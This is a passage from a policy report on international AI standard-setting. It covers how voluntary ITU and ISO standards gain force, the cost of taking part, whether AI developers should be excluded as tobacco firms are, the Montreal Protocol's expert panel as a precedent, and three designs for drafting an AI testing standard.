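### From voluntary text to obligation

Buyers can give a voluntary standard force without any new law. For example, a ministry buying a chatbot for benefit claimants might ask for testing in line with ISO/IEC 42119-2. One bidder might report results from an MLCommons benchmark and another from its own test. Both may satisfy the standard, but the second bidder has to justify its test to an official who may never have run either kind. After a few such contracts, bidders would probably choose the MLCommons benchmark to avoid having to do this.

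A seller or lender can apply the same pressure. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards. Once the equipment is installed, switching to another standard is expensive.

Regulators can also write a standard into law. Global Partners Digital (2022) notes that governments commonly use the ITU's more than 4,000 Recommendations in national legislation and regulation, although none is binding. Richard Wingfield, then the group's head of legal, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with what China and the ITU put forward because they "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves". Trade law also gives countries a reason to adopt international standards, as it does for food.

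### How well the safeguards work

Government control ended the facial-recognition project at the ITU without a vote, because the governments that objected could withhold consensus. At ISO and IEC, the national vote is a less certain check on companies. Under the rules, each national body is to take account of "all relevant interests" at home but decides how to do so, so a country with a strong AI industry may send a position that its companies largely wrote. A multinational could also have staff in several national bodies at once, much as Coca-Cola had staff on 16 Codex delegations.

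Mainly insiders can comment on proposals. The ITU publishes each proposal's title, date and sponsor, which is more than Codex reports usually include, so outsiders can trace the facial-recognition project to China Telecom. But only account holders can read the proposals themselves, and outsiders learned what the draft contained from a leak. ISO and IEC charge for most finished standards, so a campaigner may have to buy one just to see how it cites a benchmark.

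Neither the ITU nor ISO sets a ratio between companies and other participants. ISO and IEC require liaisons to be non-profit, which excludes individual companies but not the groups they fund. National bodies can refuse an applicant in the two-thirds vote, but they do not have to seek out a consumer group for every trade association they admit.

Patent rules address a narrower problem. Liaisons must accept the ISO/IEC policy on patent rights, and ITU project pages link to the patents that participants have declared. Users can therefore learn that following a standard may mean paying its author for a licence. Patent declarations don't show whether a benchmark suits one developer's models, since that advantage needs no patent.

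### The price of taking part

Sector membership of the ITU's standards arm cost at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year between 2019 and 2023, according to ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, with a reduced fee of 3,975 francs for certain companies. The full fee is small for a large AI developer, but ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, calls such fees very high "if not prohibitive" for civil society. A group can become an Associate for just over 10,000 francs, but Associates can join only one study group and cannot take part in final decisions.

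ECNL is a Category C liaison in SC 42, so it can debate drafts alongside engineers from MLCommons. Unlike them, it cannot propose a standard or lead a working group.

For smaller countries, the main burden of taking part is time and expertise. A participating national body at ISO or IEC must vote on every formal ballot. If it misses one of the main ballots on a standard, or skips two meetings in a row and has no expert at work, it gets a reminder, and it drops to observer status unless it responds satisfactorily within four weeks. ISO tries to help by pairing national bodies from developing countries with more experienced partners. A demoted body can still vote on the last two drafts of a standard, but by then other countries' experts have written the text.

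## Whether AI developers should be excluded as tobacco companies are

Engineers from AI companies can help to write standards at the ITU and ISO, whereas tobacco companies cannot even watch their treaty's conferences. Some critics think AI companies already have far too much say. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls technology firms "private legislators" and describes AI governance as a site of "outright corporate capture". The case for shutting developers out of intergovernmental standard-setting needs four premises:

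1. The industry's interest conflicts irreconcilably with the purpose of the rules.
2. Regulators can get the knowledge they need from someone else.
3. Governments can define "the industry" clearly enough to exclude it.
4. Governments will keep the industry out of their own delegations.

Excluding AI developers would be hard to justify if their interests could be reconciled with the public's. It would also be largely symbolic if company staff could still attend as members of government delegations.

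### How deep the conflict of interest goes

The tobacco treaty aims to reduce smoking, so cigarette makers lose sales when it succeeds, however responsibly they behave. Oil companies face nearly the same problem in the climate talks, although they can sell other forms of energy. In food, the conflict depends on the product. A formula maker loses customers when more mothers breastfeed, but a bakery can meet a limit on contaminants and sell as much bread as before.

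When the rule is a testing standard, an AI developer is closer to the bakery. It can pass the test and sell the model, and a disaster involving the model would hurt its business too. Its interests conflict with the public's over how much safety to require, because it bears much of the cost of a month's delay, but strangers suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for tolerating "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. People accept a similar trade for cars, but a standards body has to decide how many bad things are acceptable, and a company that earns its money from the benefits is badly placed to judge. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

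Developers could reply that their declared purpose is to serve the public. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim a mission to benefit humanity, and compares the three companies' legal structures with their conduct. According to its summary, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), structures meant to balance profit against wider duties cannot withstand financial pressure, which grows as companies prepare to sell shares to the public. A standards body should therefore treat a developer with a public-benefit charter like any other commercial company.

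That is still not an irreconcilable conflict. The tobacco guidelines also followed the release of documents showing that executives had lied for years, and nothing comparable has come out about AI developers' dealings with standards bodies. The premise would be much stronger for a body that decided whether to halt the development of larger models, because a company whose value depends on its next model could hardly help to write that rule impartially.

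### Who else has the knowledge

Researchers can buy a packet of cigarettes and test it without the manufacturer's help. They can do much the same with an AI model that anyone can download, but not with one a developer has not yet released. The NYU Center on International Cooperation says current rules are based on mistaken assumptions, including that regulators can see what happens in frontier AI development.

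Governments have other sources of information, including their own institutes, universities, former employees of the companies and the UN's 40-member scientific panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's appointment, according to Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. But a panel that reviews existing evidence cannot replace access to unreleased models.

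A law could compel a developer to hand over its test records, much as governments require cigarette makers to disclose ingredients. Drafters could then use the data without involving the company's engineers, but they might misread it, because a record of a failed cyberattack does not show whether a different setting would have made the attack work. Small countries would also struggle to enforce such a law against an American company. Regulators with legal powers can therefore get many of the facts, but the engineers' practical knowledge is harder to replace.

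### Drawing a line around the industry

Front groups are a problem even under the tobacco treaty, and campaigners' count of fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP30 included a wind-power association. A broad definition of the food industry would include farmers, supermarkets and restaurants.

The term "AI industry" plainly covers OpenAI, but it is less clear whether it covers a bank that adapts a downloaded model, a university laboratory that runs on computers donated by Google, or the chipmaker Nvidia. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A standards body could borrow this approach and exclude developers above a certain size, along with any organisation they fund.

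If a standards body used a safety law's definition of "AI developer" to decide whom to exclude, it would miss some parties with a financial interest. Nvidia can profit from looser rules on frontier models without training one, and a researcher who left OpenAI last year may still own its shares. The definition is clear enough for the best-known companies, but a company that wanted to get around the exclusion would work through people and groups whose status is less clear.

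### What governments would do

The tobacco treaty has been much more effective at keeping companies out of its conferences than at keeping their views out of government delegations. Governments would probably be even less willing to keep AI developers at a distance, because many governments want their investment. The Irish Examiner opinion piece *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* argues that policymakers are reluctant to impose rules that might drive the leading companies away.

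The American government is especially close to AI developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that it left audits to the companies' own boards and assigned no public authority to receive reports.

The companies in turn want the US government to lead abroad. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeated in September that the United States should lead. An American delegation could therefore argue for much of what these companies want even if none of its members worked for them.

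*States as Gatekeepers* (2026), a law article, warns that private actors whom states have invited into global governance have no guarantee of staying. But the premise that governments would support an exclusion looks the weakest of the four for AI at present, and would do the most damage if it proved false. If governments ignored the exclusion, the developers with the best political connections would keep their influence, while smaller companies lost theirs.

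### What developers could add

The main argument for admitting developers is that they know how their models behave. The co-chairs of the UN's AI dialogue made a broader version of this argument in their September summary, writing that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*).

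Developers also disagree with one another, which makes their claims easier to check. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Most of the statements concern American law, and Microsoft's dates from 2023.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Detailed rules on assessors' independence, including random assignment |
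| OpenAI | CAISI would become the central testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Every state law should require independent audits |
| Google | Developers would certify themselves to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license models | Outside testing as part of licensing |
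| Meta | No review before release; the government would see partly trained models instead | No mention of external audits |

In a working group, an engineer from Anthropic could challenge Meta if it exaggerated how long a test takes. Harvard's Paulo Carvão found that American companies broadly favour light regulation but are "far from monolithic". But the companies may unite against a proposal that would cost all of them money, so disagreement among them can't replace critics from outside the industry.

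Developers can also remind officials of AI's benefits. A test that wrongly fails a safe model might deprive a hospital of a useful tool, and a committee that hears only about dangers may make its standards too strict. Meta goes much further, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Hospitals and scientists could also describe AI's benefits, and they don't lose sales when a model comes out late.

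### Strict rules that suit large companies

Exclusion would also guard against developers that ask for strict rules because their rivals cannot afford them. If a standard required a $5 million outside test before each major release, one test would cost 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 10 percent for a company with revenue of $50 million.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the dominant companies of this strategy. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs safeguards but calls rules written by a few large laboratories a "cartel". The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports the same objection.

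Gomez's main precedent comes from finance. In 1975 the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings and recognised three rating firms. It published no criteria that would let others qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. The firms later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities, which helped bring on a global financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

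The rating firms are a useful warning for any body that plans to certify AI auditors, though lack of competition was only part of the problem. Bond issuers also paid for the ratings, so more firms might have competed to please them. Cohere has a stake in the argument because it competes with the companies it criticises and would be less able to afford expensive tests.

*Law Proofing the Future* supports Gomez's diagnosis, arguing that rules for a particular technology tend to favour established companies. Those companies gain a great deal from such rules, while everyone else loses a little and so has less reason to organise. It recommends relying on general law instead, such as liability for harm. That would spare small companies the cost of special tests, but courts usually hear a case only after somebody has been hurt.

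Companies can also influence a standard by making it stricter, which is easy to miss. Researchers who studied Codex looked mainly for provisions that industry had weakened. It is better to check who could afford to comply with a provision. Even then, a rule that suits OpenAI may be a good one, since a start-up's model could be as dangerous as a large company's. If the rule requires an expensive safety test, governments could keep the test and reduce its cost to small developers by publishing the method and paying for them to use it.

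Full exclusion would remove Cohere along with OpenAI, and with it one of the critics most likely to notice such a rule.

### Industry experts on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample to the case for exclusion. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it is among the most successful environmental treaties. Since 1990 a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has advised those governments, and its committees include people who work for the affected industries.

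Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel has about 18 to 22 members. Governments nominate them, and the treaty's parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. Committees of about 20 experts cover subjects such as foams and refrigeration. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or a company. They write their reports by consensus, record minority views and do not recommend policy.

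The panel and its committees admit no observers. Anyone can give them information, but they decide whom to hear. A trade association therefore has fewer rights here than at Codex, but an expert with clients in the same industry can help write the report.

In return, experts must declare their patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and research grants every year, along with certain interests of their partners and dependants. They must also name whoever pays for their participation and report any material change within 30 days.

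The published forms show how close some of them are to industry. Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the fire-suppression committee, told UNEP that he was a vice president of a consulting firm with corporate clients, whose work included halon, an ozone-depleting chemical used to fight fires. According to UNEP, Antonio Paulo Altoe, a co-chair of the foams committee, advises the polyurethane industry. UNEP's *TEAP Members* lists Ray Gluckman, who advises trade associations and companies on subjects such as the possible impact of future regulations. Officials and academics also serve. The three people who compiled TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) were an official of the US environmental agency, an independent consultant and a professor of medicine.

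The panel and its committees guide the choice of replacement technology in both rich and developing countries, according to Centro Galileo's *Business Opportunities from European Union and United States Regulations Requiring Climate-Friendly Refrigerants*. Practical experience matters for this work because a chemical that is safe for the ozone layer must also do its job, such as making foam that sets or putting out fires. Marta Pizano, a co-chair, has worked with users of the pesticide methyl bromide in many countries to find and adopt alternatives.

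It is hard to say how much industry's experts contributed to the treaty's success, since the legal deadlines also gave companies a strong reason to find substitutes. One group of these substitutes, the HFCs that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments later had to restrict them as well.

Governments were concerned enough about conflicts of interest on the panel to tighten the rules more than once. UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19* rewrote two paragraphs of the panel's code of conduct. Governments later asked the panel to revise its draft rules on when members should step aside, and in 2012 they adopted new guidelines through UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*.

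Ashley Woodcock's declaration shows the kind of tie that remains. Woodcock, a co-chair who also sits on the medical committee, chairs a research unit that has tested inhalers with less climate-damaging propellants and has helped pay for Woodcock's participation. Woodcock reports no part in the commercial side of the trials, and a charity owns the unit and receives its surplus. In the published form, Woodcock also declares a proprietary interest in matters before the panel, but then explains that the two companies concerned have none. The word "no" is probably missing from the first statement.

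Outsiders can read these interests but may never learn what was done about them, because advice on conflicts is confidential. An unwilling panel member can be removed from a topic only if three-quarters of the other members vote for it, and they may be reluctant to vote against a colleague.

The ozone panel shows that experts with industrial clients can serve a treaty that restricts their clients' products. Governments would find the panel hard to copy for AI. Many companies could profit from the move away from CFCs by selling substitutes, whereas AI engineers would be judging their own employers' products. The parties to the ozone treaty had also agreed on the goal before the experts advised on how to reach it, but governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is too much.

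Secrecy is the other difficulty. Ozone experts may withhold commercially confidential information, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. Under the same rule, the engineers who know most about an AI developer's unreleased models would often have to stay out.

### New York University's survey and principles

The ozone rules tie an expert's role to duties set in advance. *Tech at the Table* (New York University's Center on International Cooperation, September 2026) argues that AI governance lacks this. Companies already take part, but nobody has defined why a particular company is there, how officials use what it tells them, or what it must answer for afterwards.

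The paper draws on survey responses from 32 private-sector actors, the largest group of whom thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. This counts against the assumption that business always opposes regulation. But that group may be less than half of the respondents, and the paper states that the sample cannot establish the private sector's overall position. Companies willing to answer questions about governance may also be more supportive of it than those that are not. And if Gomez is right, some large companies could favour mandatory rules partly because their rivals would struggle to meet them.

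The center proposes three principles, which are easier to judge when applied to a testing standard:

- *Role-based participation* would admit a company for a stated purpose. A developer might explain how its model's settings affect a test, without gaining a say in who carries out the test.
- *Independently assessable reporting* would require information that outsiders can check. A developer that claimed a test took six weeks would have to supply the records behind the figure.
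- *Structural accountability* would build the consequences into the arrangement. A developer that concealed a bad result could lose its place, for example, under a rule that everyone knew beforehand.

The aim is to use companies' knowledge without letting their wealth determine their access. The survey does not show that the principles would achieve this. The last principle would be the hardest to carry out, because officials who depend on a company's data will hesitate to expel it.

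### Three designs for one testing standard

We can compare the options using the imaginary cyberattack test from the start of this report. In that example, most governments want an independent laboratory to run the test, but a large developer wants to add ten words that would let its own staff run it.

| Design | What it would prevent | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Developers' drafting and lobbying inside the body | Their data, corrections and criticism of one another |
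| Evidence hearings without drafting rights | Developers' control over the wording, and unrecorded advice to the drafters | Quick answers while the drafters work |
| Working-group membership with disclosure | Hidden employers, shareholdings and funding | Distance between the authors and the companies under test |

Under full exclusion, the developer could not submit the ten words, but a friendly ministry could. The drafters would then know less about where the words came from than if the developer had proposed them openly. They might also specify settings that make a dangerous model look harmless, with no engineer present to point out the mistake. Full exclusion makes most sense if governments have strong testing institutes of their own and keep company staff off their delegations.

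With evidence hearings, the standards body would send written questions to several developers and publish the answers, except for details that could help an attacker. It would then question their engineers in public, and only officials and independent experts would write the draft. A developer could still argue that outside laboratories are slow, but a rival or a university could dispute its figures before anyone settled the wording. A second hearing on the finished draft would catch some technical errors. The main weakness is that developers would choose what to reveal, so the body would need a right to see the underlying records. Hearings would also take time, and the models might change before the drafters finished.

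As members, the developer's engineers would sit in the working group as named individuals, much as on the ozone panel. They could correct a faulty setting in minutes. They could also suggest the ten words, though everyone would know who employed them. An engineer whose shares might gain from that clause should leave the discussion as well as disclose the shareholding. Experts who advise bodies under the Convention on Biological Diversity already sign an undertaking to leave if a conflict of interest is established. In AI, the rule could require half the group to leave whenever it reached an important question, and the members who stayed might include the absent engineers' friends and former colleagues.

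Evidence hearings seem best for deciding who runs the test and what counts as failure, since those decisions depend on how much risk the public should bear. Developers could take part as members in work on a technical annex covering software versions and the number of test runs. The officials in charge would have to watch closely which questions are treated as technical, because giving a model fewer attempts can change its result from a fail to a pass.
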